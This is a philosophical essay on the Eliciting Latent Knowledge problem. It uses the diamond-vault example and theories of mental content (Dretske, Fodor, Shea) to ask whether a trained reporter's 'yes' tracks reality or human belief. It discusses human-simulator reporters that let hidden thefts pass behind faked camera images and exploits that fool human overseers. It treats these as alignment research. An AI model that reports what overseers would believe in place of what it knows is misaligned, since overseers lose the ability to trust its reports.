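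But ELK researchers most need to answer a different question. Several possible mechanisms have the same loss, and the researchers want to know which of these gradient descent will produce and how to make it produce the direct translator. They couldn't learn this from any theory of content. Even if all philosophers accepted Neander's theory, the owner would know how to interpret each kind of reporter but still wouldn't know which kind the training had produced. The main difference between the two problems is that Fodor starts from a mechanism whose dispositions are fixed and asks which of its responses are mistakes, whereas in ELK the dispositions are in doubt.

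The answers to the two questions can also vary independently. Two laboratories could end up with human simulators that have identical mechanisms but were trained for different purposes. One laboratory trained its simulator as the vault's designers did, by asking whether the diamond was in the room in cases that people could judge. The other wanted to study how people react to faked images, so it asked what a human would believe and included plenty of fakes in the data. It seems natural to say that "yes" means B in the laboratory that studied fakes, but much less clear that it does in the one that asked about the diamond.

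The philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment separates mechanism from content more drastically. Lightning strikes a swamp and by coincidence produces an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. His friends and family would notice no difference. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories, the standard teleological theories imply that Swampman has no beliefs or perceptions, because no history of selection or learning has given his brain states a function. On Shea's theory, as Landau and Keren explain, Swampman's states could acquire content once he had begun to interact with his surroundings and learn from the results. If such theories are right, a human simulator whose weights had come together by chance would let through the same thefts as a trained one, even though its "yes" would at first mean nothing.

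The danger to the owner therefore depends on the mechanism. When a human simulator answers "yes" about a plan that uses a faked image to hide a theft, the owner approves the plan and loses the diamond, whether the "yes" means T and is false or means B and is true.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) draws a related distinction between the contents a neural network represents and the vehicles of those contents, which are internal signals whose function is to carry content. Someone who found the signal behind the reporter's "yes" would have a candidate vehicle but would still have to work out its content. But if they could also trace how the reporter computes the signal, they might learn whether it was a human simulator, and the owner could act on that without waiting for a theory of content.

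If "yes" means B, the reporter has been answering the wrong question, but the owner can't fix this by asking a better one, such as "Is the diamond really there, whatever the camera shows?" The human simulator computes what a human would answer to whatever question it receives, and a human who saw a perfect fake would say "yes" to this question too. Checking that the system understands the words wouldn't help either. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model understands a question if it can predict people's answers to almost any hypothetical question that would clarify the terms, and a good human simulator could pass this test. To get different answers about hidden thefts, the designers have to change what the reporter computes.

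### Not knowing the content and there being none to know

There is a fact about which mechanism the training produced, even though the owner doesn't know it. Once training has ended, the weights determine how the reporter will answer on every input, including inputs nobody has tried. A real reporter might translate in some situations and simulate in others, and that would also be a fact about its weights. In this respect the owner is merely ignorant, and could learn more by testing the reporter on a hidden theft or by understanding the network better.

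The content of "yes", however, may be indeterminate. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined translators who write rival manuals for an unfamiliar language. The manuals fit everything the speakers do but give some of their sentences different meanings. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* stresses that Quine thought there was no fact about which of the rival meanings such a sentence has, not merely that the right one was hard to discover. If he was right, someone could know the reporter's weights, its training history and every answer it would ever give, and still be unable to say whether its "yes" means T or B, because nothing would be left to find out.

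Few of the theories discussed so far reach such a sweeping conclusion, but some of their supporters accept indeterminacy in particular cases. *Living with semantic indeterminacy* continues Bergman's defence of this position, which compares indeterminate content with vagueness. The word "bald" has no sharp boundary, yet it clearly applies to some people and clearly not to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories reports Bergman's earlier argument that the indeterminacy of the frog's state is mild in this way and need not spread to human beliefs. This indeterminacy would also explain why philosophers keep disagreeing about what the frog represents.

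Treating the reporter similarly would make its "yes" definitely true when the diamond is there and looks safe, since T and B both hold. When the diamond is gone but looks safe, there would be no fact about whether "yes" was true. This is odd, because the second case is the one that led people to worry about the reporter. The owner can still say that the reporter failed in that case without knowing the content of its internal state, because the owner asked a question in English and the correct answer is "no".

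Disagreement among philosophers does not by itself show that there is no fact to disagree about, since they may not have found the right theory yet. If Neander's theory could be extended to reporters, the human simulator's "yes" would have a fairly definite content. The agreement of T and B in training shows only that someone who knew just the cases and the labels could not work out the content, not that the content is indeterminate.

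### The problem as ordinary underdetermination

Scientists often have data that fit more than one hypothesis. The question of which reporter results from training looks like a case of this, and Bayes' theorem shows what the data can contribute. Let H_T be the hypothesis that the labels follow T, and H_B the hypothesis that they follow B. Then

P(H_T | data) / P(H_B | data) = [P(H_T) / P(H_B)] · [P(data | H_T) / P(data | H_B)]

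In the example, both hypotheses predict all 1,000 labels equally well, so the last fraction is 1. Someone who thought H_T three times as likely as H_B before seeing the data should still think so afterwards. Any preference must come from elsewhere, such as the relative simplicity of the hypotheses. Gradient descent has an inductive bias, which means that it tends to find some of the functions that fit the data rather than others. This bias plays the same role as the initial odds, although gradient descent doesn't weigh hypotheses like a scientist. The designers therefore have to find either data on which the hypotheses make different predictions or a training procedure whose bias favours the direct translator.

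This description covers most of the difficulty without using any notion of content, but it leaves out one complication. A scientist choosing between two hypotheses can usually look for an experiment for which they predict different results. Here the obvious experiment favours the wrong hypothesis. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI system that is unsure whether its task concerns strawberries or things that look like strawberries to a human could test this by making a convincing plastic strawberry. The human would press the button, and the system would conclude that its task concerns things that look like strawberries. The vault has the same problem if the people who label a faked image see only the video and the actions. They will write "yes", which is evidence for H_B. If H_B gives this label a probability of 99 per cent and H_T gives it 1 per cent, a single such case would turn odds of three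 to one in favour of H_T into odds of 33 to one against it. The designers can avoid this only if they can find out what happened without relying on the image.

Describing the problem in terms of content is still useful, partly because it discourages hasty conclusions, such as that a human simulator lies about the diamond. A lie requires more than a false answer, and if the state behind the "yes" means B, the reporter has no state that misrepresents the diamond. Christiano and colleagues avoid the issue by choosing questions about the diamond and the camera. The answers to these questions don't depend on whether the AI system is lying or what it is trying to do.

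It also shows why correlations are weak evidence of what a signal inside a network represents. Suppose a researcher searches the reporter for a signal that is on exactly when T holds, and finds one that fits all 1,000 cases but also fits B. Landau and Keren make this criticism of a more ambitious claim, that large models come to represent reality in the same way, which is based on their internal encodings becoming more alike. They argue that measures of similarity can't determine what the encodings represent. They also cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that the number of possible chance correlations between a model's activations and a given property grows with the size of the model. After correcting for this growth, Gröger and colleagues found that much of the reported similarity between models disappeared. A large reporter might contain many signals that match T in the data, and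 some of them might have nothing to do with either the diamond or human belief.

Theories of content rely on facts about a mechanism besides correlation, such as what it is sensitive to, which of its responses are means to others, and what its outputs are used for. These facts may distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator even where both give the same answers. A designer could try to reward the features that mark a direct translator without first deciding which theory of content is true.

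The notion of content is hardest to avoid in the case of the predictor. The human simulator's answer is a counterexample to a training strategy only if the predictor knows the diamond is gone. If the predictor had no information about the theft, a direct translator would also answer "yes", without failing to report what the system knows. Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of knowledge and rely on cases where it seems clear. Although the English meaning of the owner's question determines what the question is about, it doesn't determine whether anything inside the predictor is about the diamond rather than the images the camera will show.

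## What the predictor's own states represent

The designers rewarded the predictor for forecasting camera images, not for being right about the diamond. If its internal states represent only images, a direct translator would have no representation of the room to translate into human terms.

In an appendix to their report, Christiano and colleagues list seven features of a case that together strongly suggest a system knew a better answer than the one it gave. They use this list instead of a definition of knowledge, and they would count a possible case that clearly has all seven features as compelling evidence against a training strategy.

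### Seven signs of knowledge

Suppose an AI system answers "yes" to "Is the diamond in the room?" when "no" would be the better answer. Christiano and colleagues would accept this as a counterexample only if the question is unambiguously about something in the real world, both in this case and in the training cases. Questions about miasma, the bad air once blamed for disease, fail this test. If people believe that miasma causes flu and the AI system predicts illness from viruses, it is unclear how the system should answer their questions about miasma.

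The two answers must also be very different, as "yes" and "no" are, and not like two estimates of the diamond's position that differ by a millimetre. Whatever the question is about must have observable effects that people roughly understand. The system must also understand how people talk about it; that is, it can predict what they would say, even about hypothetical cases, and it would answer correctly wherever people can judge the matter, if doing so lowered its loss.

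A system could meet all these conditions and have no information about this particular theft. They only rule out excuses, such as that the question was vague or that the system didn't understand it. The other features connect the diamond with the system's success:

- The diamond matters to the loss. The best prediction depends on whether the diamond is there, and a different fact would have made different predictions best.
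- Some feature of the system's computation is robustly correlated with the diamond's presence, and this correlation is a cause of the lower loss.
- In the case at hand, the system's output gets a much lower loss in the real world, where the diamond is gone, than it would if the diamond were there. The same feature is responsible for the difference.

An internal signal that correlates with a theft can lower a predictor's loss. Suppose that in one training clip in ten, someone feeds the camera a picture of the diamond for a while and then stops, so that the last frame shows the real room. In half of these clips, the diamond is gone. A predictor with no information about the theft can do no better than give each of the two possible last frames a probability of 0.5. A predictor with an internal signal for the theft might give the correct frame 0.99. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the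 probability given to what the camera shows, the first predictor's loss on that frame is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 and the second's is −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01. The signal therefore reduces the loss by 0.68 on each such clip, or about 0.07 on average over all clips. Training will tend to keep the signal because it correlates with the theft.

The condition about the case at hand is harder to meet. If a theft is hidden behind a fake image that never ends and matches the real view pixel for pixel, the camera shows exactly what it would have shown if the diamond had stayed, so the forecast gets the same loss either way. Christiano and colleagues speak only of "some kind of counterfactual", and a different comparison might allow the condition to be met. The condition is easier to meet when the fake merely fools people, because the loss depends on every pixel. If the fake differs from the real view in ways that no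 human would notice, a forecast that includes those differences gets a lower loss than it would if the diamond were there.

One might think that the predictor knows about the theft even when the fake is perfect. The signal could be on in this case too, because the predictor learned it from clips where the fake ended. If so, the last condition isn't necessary for knowledge. Christiano and colleagues agree that their conditions aren't necessary, but their reason is that they can imagine a case that meets all the conditions and in which the system still doesn't seem to know. Such a case would show that the conditions aren't sufficient. The list is best read as a description of clear cases, and Christiano and colleagues leave the final decision to human judgment.

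### Content as what explains success

The condition that a correlation must cause the lower loss closely resembles one in philosophy. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) sets aside beliefs, desires and consciousness and asks how simpler internal states get their content. One can therefore apply the theory to the predictor without deciding whether it has a mind.

Shea calls an outcome a task function if it meets two conditions. The system must produce it robustly, which means across a range of inputs and circumstances, and either someone designed the system to produce it or a process such as natural selection or learning with feedback has stabilised it. The system produces the outcome by processing internal states according to an algorithm, which can exploit relations between those states and the surroundings. These relations include correlation and structural correspondence,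 in which relations among the internal states mirror relations among things outside. On his account, a state's content comes from whichever exploitable relation explains the system's success at the task. The explanation must be "unmediated", so the relation must explain the success itself rather than merely accompany another relation that does.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes what may be the most famous example of structural correspondence. Rats have place cells, each of which is most active when the animal is in a certain place. Cells for neighbouring places have strong excitatory connections. In several models of how rats plan, the brain runs through this network to find the shortest route to a goal while the rat is not moving along it. The routes are good because the connections between cells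 match the layout of the places.

Shea thinks it is no accident that robust success and exploitable relations occur together. Selection and learning favour outcomes that a system can reach in varying conditions, and Shea argues in a reply to critics that internal computation over states with exploitable relations is a good way to reach them.

The predictor seems to fit this pattern well. Its designers built it to forecast images, and gradient descent stabilised its success at this, so accurate forecasting is a task function on either ground. The correlation between its signal and the theft helps to explain the success. But several correlations can meet Christiano and colleagues' condition at once. The signal also correlates with the empty pedestal in the last frame, and both correlations help to lower the loss. This doesn't matter for their purposes, since they ask only whether some feature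 has the right connection with whatever the question is about. Shea's theory is meant to determine what the signal represents, which requires choosing between the correlations.

The same choice arises for the direct translator, which, according to the footnote by Christiano and colleagues, would go from the predictor's net to reality and from there to the human's net. They call each net's relation to the world a "real" correspondence. Let p be this correspondence for the predictor's nodes and h the one for the human's nodes. The direct translator then computes

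h⁻¹ ∘ p

This is p followed by h in reverse, and it defines a translator only if p is definite. If p maps the signal to the theft, the translator sets the human node for the diamond's location, but if p maps it to the empty pedestal in the last frame, the translator sets the node for what the camera will show. So if it is indeterminate what the predictor's states represent, it is also indeterminate which reporter is the direct translator. The footnote's only account of what makes a correspondence real is that it causes the predictions to be good. The footnote mentions a better philosophical understanding of this relation as one possible approach to ELK, though perhaps not a necessary one. Shea's theory could provide that understanding if it can settle whether the signal represents the theft or the image.

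### Diamonds or images of diamonds

For a concrete version of the predictor, Christiano and colleagues describe a model with an internal state z. One part of the model produces probabilities for z from the first part of the video and the actions, and another part does so after also seeing the outcome. A third part turns z into a video. The loss is roughly

loss = KL(z expected beforehand, z inferred afterwards) − log P(video | z)

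KL measures how far two probability distributions differ. The first term penalises the model for expecting something other than what it later infers, and the second rewards it for giving a high probability to the video the camera recorded. The formula contains no term for the diamond.

Someone could argue from this that z represents only images. The predictor succeeds when the pixels it predicts match the camera's, and the most direct explanation of a match is that z correlates with the camera's pixels. The diamond helps explain the match only through its effect on those pixels. This is the problem of near and distant causes again, with the camera image in place of the light on the frog's retina.

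The argument confuses what counts as success with what explains it. A rat succeeds when it reaches food, but its place cells represent locations. Similarly, the predictor's success could consist entirely in matching pixels and still depend on tracking a diamond. Suppose the theft signal affects several forecasts: the bare pedestal after the fake image ends, a bulge in the robber's bag as he passes a second camera, and the owner's expression when she opens the vault the next morning. These have almost nothing in common as images, so an explanation in terms of pixels would have to list them, and the list would grow with every new kind of clip. Reading the signal as "the diamond is gone" explains them all and lets us predict that the signal will help with clips nobody has recorded yet.

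This is a good argument that the predictor represents diamonds, but it depends on how the predictor works. Another predictor might make the same forecasts but have learned each of these regularities separately, with one signal for bare pedestals and another for bulging bags. The theft would then explain much less about any one signal. So we can't tell from the loss alone whether a predictor represents diamonds. This difficulty is easy to miss with the Bayes net, as with the Game of Life world, because the net's inventors decided what its nodes were about.

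Shea mentions a similar dispute in psychology, over whether infants represent other people's beliefs or just keep track of their behaviour, and notes that such disputes often remain when the facts about sensitivities and behaviour are settled. The dispute about the vault could persist in the same way for a predictor whose workings fall somewhere between the two just described.

Christiano and colleagues' seven conditions don't determine whether a state represents the diamond or its image. A signal counts as evidence of knowledge about the diamond if it is robustly correlated with the diamond and lowers the loss for that reason, even if it could equally well be about images. This is a sensible way to look for counterexamples, because the owner wants to learn about the theft and any state that reveals it would help. But "knowledge" then means less than it does for people. We wouldn't normally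 say that someone knows the diamond is gone if it was unclear whether any of their thoughts were about diamonds.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes a thought experiment about a system similar to the vault's predictor. Millions of people receive a brain implant at birth that records everything they perceive and do, and a neural network learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Its data are far richer than any camera's, but like the vault's predictor, it learns only from records that others have made. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the richness of the data doesn't guarantee that the network's states refer to anything in the world. In a later summary on the Brains Blog, they argue that a model that takes in images still needs the right learning history before it represents more than patterns in those images.

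### Language models as predictors

Coelho Mollo and Millière focus mainly on large language models, in which people can study the question now. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of texts. These texts connect the model to the world much as the camera connects the predictor to the room. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that the activations of such models refer to things in the world and have truth conditions. Others doubt that training on text could produce such states.

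Coelho Mollo and Millière think a state can represent something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and training, or some other selection process, favoured it for carrying that information. They think language models' states can carry such information because people who live in the world write the texts. The connection is indirect, but people also learn about quarks and ancient cities through books and instruments. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) agrees that indirectness is no obstacle. Williams is less confident, because people so often write about things that are absent, past, invented or false. The word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. Still, texts about coconuts might carry information about what coconuts are like, even if they carry little about where any coconut is.

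Most of the dispute is about selection. The main argument is based on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Developers fine-tune a model to meet certain norms, including factual accuracy, which depends on how the world is. Internal states that help the model give accurate answers survive this training because of the information they carry. The conclusion is that these states have the function of carrying information about the world.

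The step from accuracy to survival is weak, because much fine-tuning rewards answers that human raters approve of, and raters approve of some false answers. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that a language model's selection history gets its connection with the world from the raters. He argues that teleosemantics became credible by explaining creatures that evolution selected for functions such as feeding and fleeing, and that it loses its explanatory force when the standard is whether some language is adequate. A chatbot that repeats its rater's mistake is still rewarded, whereas a frog that swallows a pellet gets no nourishment, whatever anyone believes about the pellet.

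The example of quarks doesn't answer this objection, because the problem is that the reward follows the rater's belief when belief and fact disagree, however long or short the chain from the world to the model. In the terms used for the vault, fine-tuning with raters favours B over T wherever they differ, and otherwise favours neither. The argument from fine-tuning is much stronger where the reward depends on something other than opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary mentions recent models that control robots and learn from combinations of images, language and movements. Training keeps some of these models' states because those states help them choose actions that bring about a certain result, such as picking up a cup, and whether a robot arm has picked up a cup doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

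Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training alone may sometimes be enough. Their example is a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game from records of games. Which moves are legal depends on where the pieces are, so a state that tracks the board helps predict them. Researchers who looked inside such models found states that encode the position and affect the output. Training seems to have selected these states for carrying information about the board.

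However, the moves recorded so far determine the position. The record can never imply one position while the pieces stand in another, so the example can't show whether the state represents the board or a complicated property of the record. The vault is different because the video doesn't determine what is in the room. Success with board games shows that a model trained on prediction can build an organised summary of whatever underlies its data. It is weaker evidence about how a model represents facts that the data leave open.

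*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reaches the opposite conclusion from the same kind of theory. It argues that language models have difficulty meeting the teleosemantic requirement of a suitable selection history. On this account, their internal features after pre-training represent co-occurrence statistics (which expressions tend to appear together). Fine-tuning then redirects the features towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and in people's annotations of the model's outputs.

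One can fill in the argument as follows. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, so its states have the function of carrying information about text. Fine-tuning rewards it for answers that people judge to be good, so the function changes to carrying information about what people believe. If this is right, a fine-tuned language model is something like a human simulator throughout. The predictor's own states would represent what people believe about the world, so the problem would no longer be that a reporter fails to pass on what the predictor represents about the world.

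The first half of the argument moves quickly from what training rewards to what states represent. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call a related inference the "redescription fallacy". This inference starts from the fact that pre-training minimises errors in predicting tokens and concludes that predicting tokens is all a model does. They point out that a learning objective doesn't completely describe the system it shaped. This doesn't refute the ICML paper, which is about content rather than abilities, and which itself argues that a system can have one ability relevant to the world, understanding, without states directed at the world. But the argument has the same gap as the one about pixels, because even if predicting text is the only success that counts, the explanation of that success may involve more than text.

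The second half also has a gap. Suppose that, after pre-training, some state carries information about where cities are. Fine-tuning rewards correct answers to questions about geography, and the model comes to rely on this state more. That might only give the state a new use, and it is not obvious why it would make the state represent beliefs about cities instead. Such a change is most plausible where raters are wrong often enough to alter what the state responds to. Where raters are nearly always right, anyone who says that fine-tuning selects for human beliefs has to explain why it doesn't select for the facts that make most of those beliefs true, or for the annotations themselves, which correspond to the button press in Yudkowsky's example.

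Some philosophers drop the idea that the model represents the world at all. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, treats it as a model in the scientific sense and concludes that it represents a class of appropriate linguistic production that its makers have constructed. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) holds that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply the data and feedback, who can easily distort those truths.

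### Structural correspondence

Williams instead starts from the structure of a model's states. Many language models take in and produce only text, and apart from signals from human feedback, they are trained only on text. He calls this the text-boundedness challenge and illustrates it with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. A very intelligent octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually replies to one of the islanders in the other's place. It has never encountered a coconut, so it seems unable to represent one, however well it replies to messages about coconuts.

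An appeal to structure might help because a model's states can mirror the world without direct contact with it. In a study discussed by Williams and by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Abdou and colleagues gave three language models phrases containing colour terms and compared the resulting activations. Terms for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, although the models had learned from text and had never seen a colour. The correspondence was modest but statistically significant.

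Williams warns against concluding from this that the models represent colours, because structural correspondences are very easy to find. Someone can pair any seven states of a machine with the days of the week and then define a relation among the states that mirrors the order of the days. A theory that relied on correspondence alone would imply that almost everything represents almost everything else. So Williams, like Shea, requires the system to exploit the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. He thinks language models might meet this condition and so represent the world, but that only evidence about particular models can settle whether they do.

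The most serious rival explanation is that the model's states match the colours only because they match how people use colour words. If people use "red" and "orange" together more often than "red" and "green", the co-occurrence of colour terms will mirror the similarities between colours, and a model that has learned only how the terms co-occur will match the colours too. The ICML paper's account of pre-training would explain the result this way, and comparing activations with colours doesn't rule it out. Deciding between the explanations would require a task on which the model does well because its states match the colours, and on which it would have done badly if they had matched only the words. A text-bound model has few such tasks, because text supplies both its questions and the standard for its answers. Text-boundedness is therefore a problem for Williams's approach as well.

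### What is left to translate

The ICML paper's worry about fine-tuning applies directly to the vault's reporter, because people's beliefs determine the labels that train it. But the predictor learns from the camera, which records the same image whatever anyone believes. So even if the paper is right about language models, it gives us at most a reason to think that the predictor represents patterns in images, and no reason to think that it represents human beliefs about the diamond.

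The predictor might still have a state for such beliefs, since it may need to forecast what people will do. Christiano and colleagues mention that a neuron might stand for "human thinks there is a diamond", and suggest that one might recognise it by its relations to other neurons. The problem is worse in a language model, because what people believe affects nearly every sentence in the training data. States that track belief would therefore lower the loss almost everywhere, while states that track the facts would lower it further only where the facts affect the text in ways that beliefs do not.

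A predictor could also represent the world without representing diamonds. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that the contents of an AI system's states may be partly or wholly "alien", because its training differs so much from human learning. This needn't prevent translation. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that describes the world as constantly changing physical fields. Someone asks it whether a chair is the same one they sat on a minute ago. The system may have no single state for the chair, but it should answer "yes" if the chair looks the same because it has stayed where it was. If someone has secretly replaced the chair with a copy, "yes" would be clearly wrong. A translator only needs the facts about the fields, as the system represents them, to settle which of these happened.

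More worryingly, a sufficiently complicated reporter could seem to translate when there is nothing to translate. Christiano and colleagues observe that when familiar human concepts are a very complicated function of a model's internals, a reporter can "make up" the structure people are looking for. This is again the problem that correspondences are too easy to construct. Suppose the predictor is in a different internal state in each of the owner's 1,000 training cases. A reporter could store a list that pairs each state with its label. This reporter would match every label even if the predictor carried no information about the diamond, and it would have no basis for answering in the next case.

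## Better training data as a way to fix content

The obvious fix for a reporter that merely stores its labels is more data. The designers could look for cases in which only one of T and B holds, since more cases like the first thousand wouldn't separate the two. Christiano and colleagues consider three increasingly ambitious ways of getting such data. One can also read each as a proposal about content, because if "yes" means whatever condition the training history singled out, a better history might make it mean T.

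### Dretske's learning period

*Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) makes a proposal of this kind about people. A patch of blue ink on a map means that there is water at a certain place because mapmakers gave blue ink the job of carrying that information, and it still means this when a mapmaker puts it in the wrong place. Dretske thinks neurons acquire jobs like this when someone learns a concept, although nobody assigns them. A teacher shows a child birds and other things and corrects the child's answers until the child can pick out the birds. Some structure in the child's head now responds to the information that a thing is a bird, and this information becomes the structure's content. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", the structure has misrepresented the airplane.

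The proposal solves the disjunction problem only if the learning period differs from what comes after it. Fodor raised two objections in 1984, both described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories. The first is that learning has no clear end, since children long continue to mix correct and incorrect uses of a word. The second is more damaging. Suppose a student finishes learning to recognise dogs and immediately takes a fox for a dog. If the fox had turned up just before the training ended, it would have triggered the same signal. So one could equally say that the student learned "dog or fox" and is right about the fox. Replying that the teacher meant the student to learn "dog" explains one person's content by another's.

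The simplest ELK strategy also has a learning period, in which the reporter trains on easy cases that people can label reliably. The human simulator gets all of these right. When a robber later hides a theft behind a faked image, it says the diamond is still there, and it would have said the same during training if anyone had included such a case. Fodor's objection likewise describes a case that the training left out and points out that what the system learned had already settled its response. He concludes that the content may have been a disjunction all along, just as Christiano and colleagues conclude that the reporter may have been a human simulator.

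The vault's designers can appeal to their intentions without arguing in a circle, because they aren't trying to explain where all content comes from. But the appeal doesn't help, because gradient descent fits the reporter to the labels, and the designers' intentions affect the reporter only through those labels.

One could defend Dretske by considering what the teacher would have done if the fox had appeared during training. The teacher would have corrected the student, and a few more lessons might have removed the mistake. On this view, the training history fixes the content as "dog" because the teacher would have corrected any other response. This gives a reason to exclude foxes, although a defender would still have to describe the corrections without mentioning what the teacher believes. In the vault case, the same reasoning favours the wrong condition, because if a well-hidden theft had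 appeared in the training data, the labeller would have written "yes" and training would have reinforced the human simulator's answer.

Dretske considers a rival content that no lesson would exclude. All water contains oxygen atoms, so every sample that a child learns to call "water" also contains oxygen. He asks why the child's concept doesn't mean "contains oxygen", and replies that the child has not become sensitive to oxygen, as we could show by offering the child some rust or air. The concept's content depends on which properties of the samples cause the child's response.

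This reply seems right about water, but it is hard to reconcile with his view of the airplane. The child's response to rust helps to fix the content even though no lesson included rust. If responses to things outside the lessons count, the child's response to airplanes should count too, and then the child may have learned "bird or airplane". *Meaning Seminar Notes Week 6*, from a course at the University of Houston, makes this objection with mice and shrews. If shrews trigger a signal after the lessons, the disposition to respond to them suggests that the signal meant "mouse or shrew" from the start.

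A later theory avoids the difficulty by counting only actual causes. According to Artiga (2012), Jesse Prinz drew on Dretske's learning period and required a concept's content to be something that caused the concept to arise. No fox helped produce the student's concept of a dog, so foxes are not part of its content, even if a fox would have triggered the concept. This requirement doesn't exclude the labeller's belief, because the belief was present during the learning period. In all 600 of the owner's cases labelled "yes", the diamond was in place, the labeller believed it was, and both the diamond's presence and the belief helped produce the label.

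According to Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content*, such theories generally aim to specify a type of situation in which only the thing a symbol refers to can cause the symbol, and they take the symbol's content from what causes it there. The vault's designers similarly need training cases in which only the diamond's presence can earn a "yes".

### Tricks that the operator labels

The first of the three strategies puts a trusted person in charge of the vault's actuators. This operator tries to fool other people who see the video and the actions, and then labels whether the diamond is still there. An operator who has swapped the diamond for a fake knows it is gone and writes "no", although everyone watching would have written "yes".

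Operators can produce such cases because they only have to think of one good trick, while an observer has to think of the same one to detect it. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with 100 software vulnerabilities that a person might discover. The operator finds numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone exploited them, and concludes that the camera is working. If observers think of three vulnerabilities at random, they will miss the one the operator used in about 97 of every 100 cases, and a reporter that simulates an observer will get those cases wrong. The direct translator will get them right whenever the predictor has modeled the trick.

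This data therefore excludes B, the condition that an ordinary observer would believe the diamond is there, but not the condition that a more thorough observer would believe it. The operator's plan may surprise the observer, but the observer could follow it if the operator explained it, because both use the same human picture of the world. A reporter could use that picture to make the best inference it can from the predicted video and the actions, checking for all 100 vulnerabilities. It would miss a trick only if the predictor also missed it, and then the direct translator would be wrong too. So no case in the new data favours the direct translator over this reporter.

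Let B₁ be the condition that someone who had made this thorough inference would believe the diamond is there. B₁ and T differ when an attack depends on something entirely missing from human understanding. In one such attack, the vault's AI system corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors, under conditions that look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the physics. The reporter that tracks B₁ would answer "yes" in this case. Operators could not have put such an attack in the training data, because they also choose their plans from what humans understand.

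Something similar would happen if Fodor's student had a better teacher. A teacher who knows about foxes can show the student some and so rule out the content "dog or fox". But if even the teacher mistakes some other animal for a dog, the lessons won't rule out "dog or that animal".

### Labels from people who understand more

If the problem is that operators know too little, one could teach them more. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for all the ordinary ways people learn about the world, from reading books to running experiments. The second strategy uses AI assistants to do this much faster. The assistants might be untrustworthy, and researchers have proposed several ways to prevent this, such as debate and iterated amplification. Very roughly, these proposals train assistants only on tasks that people can keep dividing until they can check each piece. Christiano and colleagues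 assume for the sake of argument that this works and that the assistants honestly explain whatever they find.

Once an operator has learned about the transistors, they can stage the attack that no operator could have thought of before and label it correctly. A reporter that tracks B₁ gets this case wrong, so the new data rules out B₁.

The counterexample to this strategy concerns the amount of computation it needs. Gradient descent built the predictor's picture of the world by making whatever changes improved its predictions, whereas people have to understand each change they make to their own. There is no reason to expect the two processes to need the same amount of computation to acquire the same knowledge. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does, which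 might take far more computation to train. They want a solution to ELK that needs only a little more computation than training the vault's AI system without one. Within that budget, the assistants may be unable to teach people everything the predictor has learned.

The remaining rival is B₂, the condition that people would believe the diamond is there after doing all the science the budget can pay for. A reporter that tracks B₂ gets every training case right, as far as anyone can tell. It fails when the AI system uses knowledge that this science did not produce.

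If a theory derives content from history, the content of a reporter's "yes" can depend on a budget, which may seem strange. An unlimited budget might have produced labelled examples of every attack that the predictor understands, but the theory has to use the history that took place. A case that is missing because nobody could afford it therefore counts the same as one that is missing because nobody thought of it.

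The third strategy, imitative generalization, tries to give people the results of gradient descent directly. It has three steps:

- Consider all the changes that people could make to their picture of the world.
- Train a model to predict what forecasts people would make, with AI assistance, after adopting any given change.
- Search for the change that leads to the best forecasts.

People then adopt the winning change and use it to operate the vault and write labels. If the search finds as good a picture as the predictor's using the same amount of computation, people will know about attacks they would have missed with ordinary science, and their labels will exclude B₂.

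This would work if the new picture added facts about transistors and kept the old ideas of diamonds and robbers. But the picture that gives the best forecasts may not include the idea of a diamond. People who adopted it could predict the video very well, but it is not clear how they could write labels about anything else. The strategy would then supply no data about T, so every content that agrees with the observations would remain possible, including B₂ and any other condition that someone might read into the new picture.

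Christiano and colleagues don't think this makes the situation hopeless. Suppose aliens who were simulating our universe gave us their program, a computer fast enough to run it, and a way to turn its states into video. Discovering the program's rules might have taken humanity tens of thousands of years, but working out which parts of the program correspond to tables and people might take only a few, and the right answer might be obvious once found. They admit, though, that asking how people would recognise the correct correspondence takes them back to where they started. This is the question of what the states of the new picture represent, and people would have to answer it before they could label cases about the diamond.

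### When the labels are wrong

The argument so far has assumed that all the labels are correct. Correct labels for easy cases favour neither T nor B, but a wrong label that the human simulator copies favours B.

Suppose the owner collects another 1,000 cases. In 940 ordinary cases, everyone can see what happened. In another 50, operators hide a theft and correctly label the case "no". In the last 10, a real robber uses an exploit that nobody understands, and people label the cases "yes" because the diamond seems to be there. Each reporter gives a probability of 0.99 to the answer it favours. The logarithmic loss from the predictor's example is then about 0.01 when that answer matches the label and 4.61 when it doesn't.

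| What "yes" tracks | Labels missed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| T, whether the diamond is there | 10 | 0.056 |
| B, what an ordinary observer would believe | 50 | 0.240 |
| B₁, what the most thorough human inference would conclude | 0 | 0.010 |

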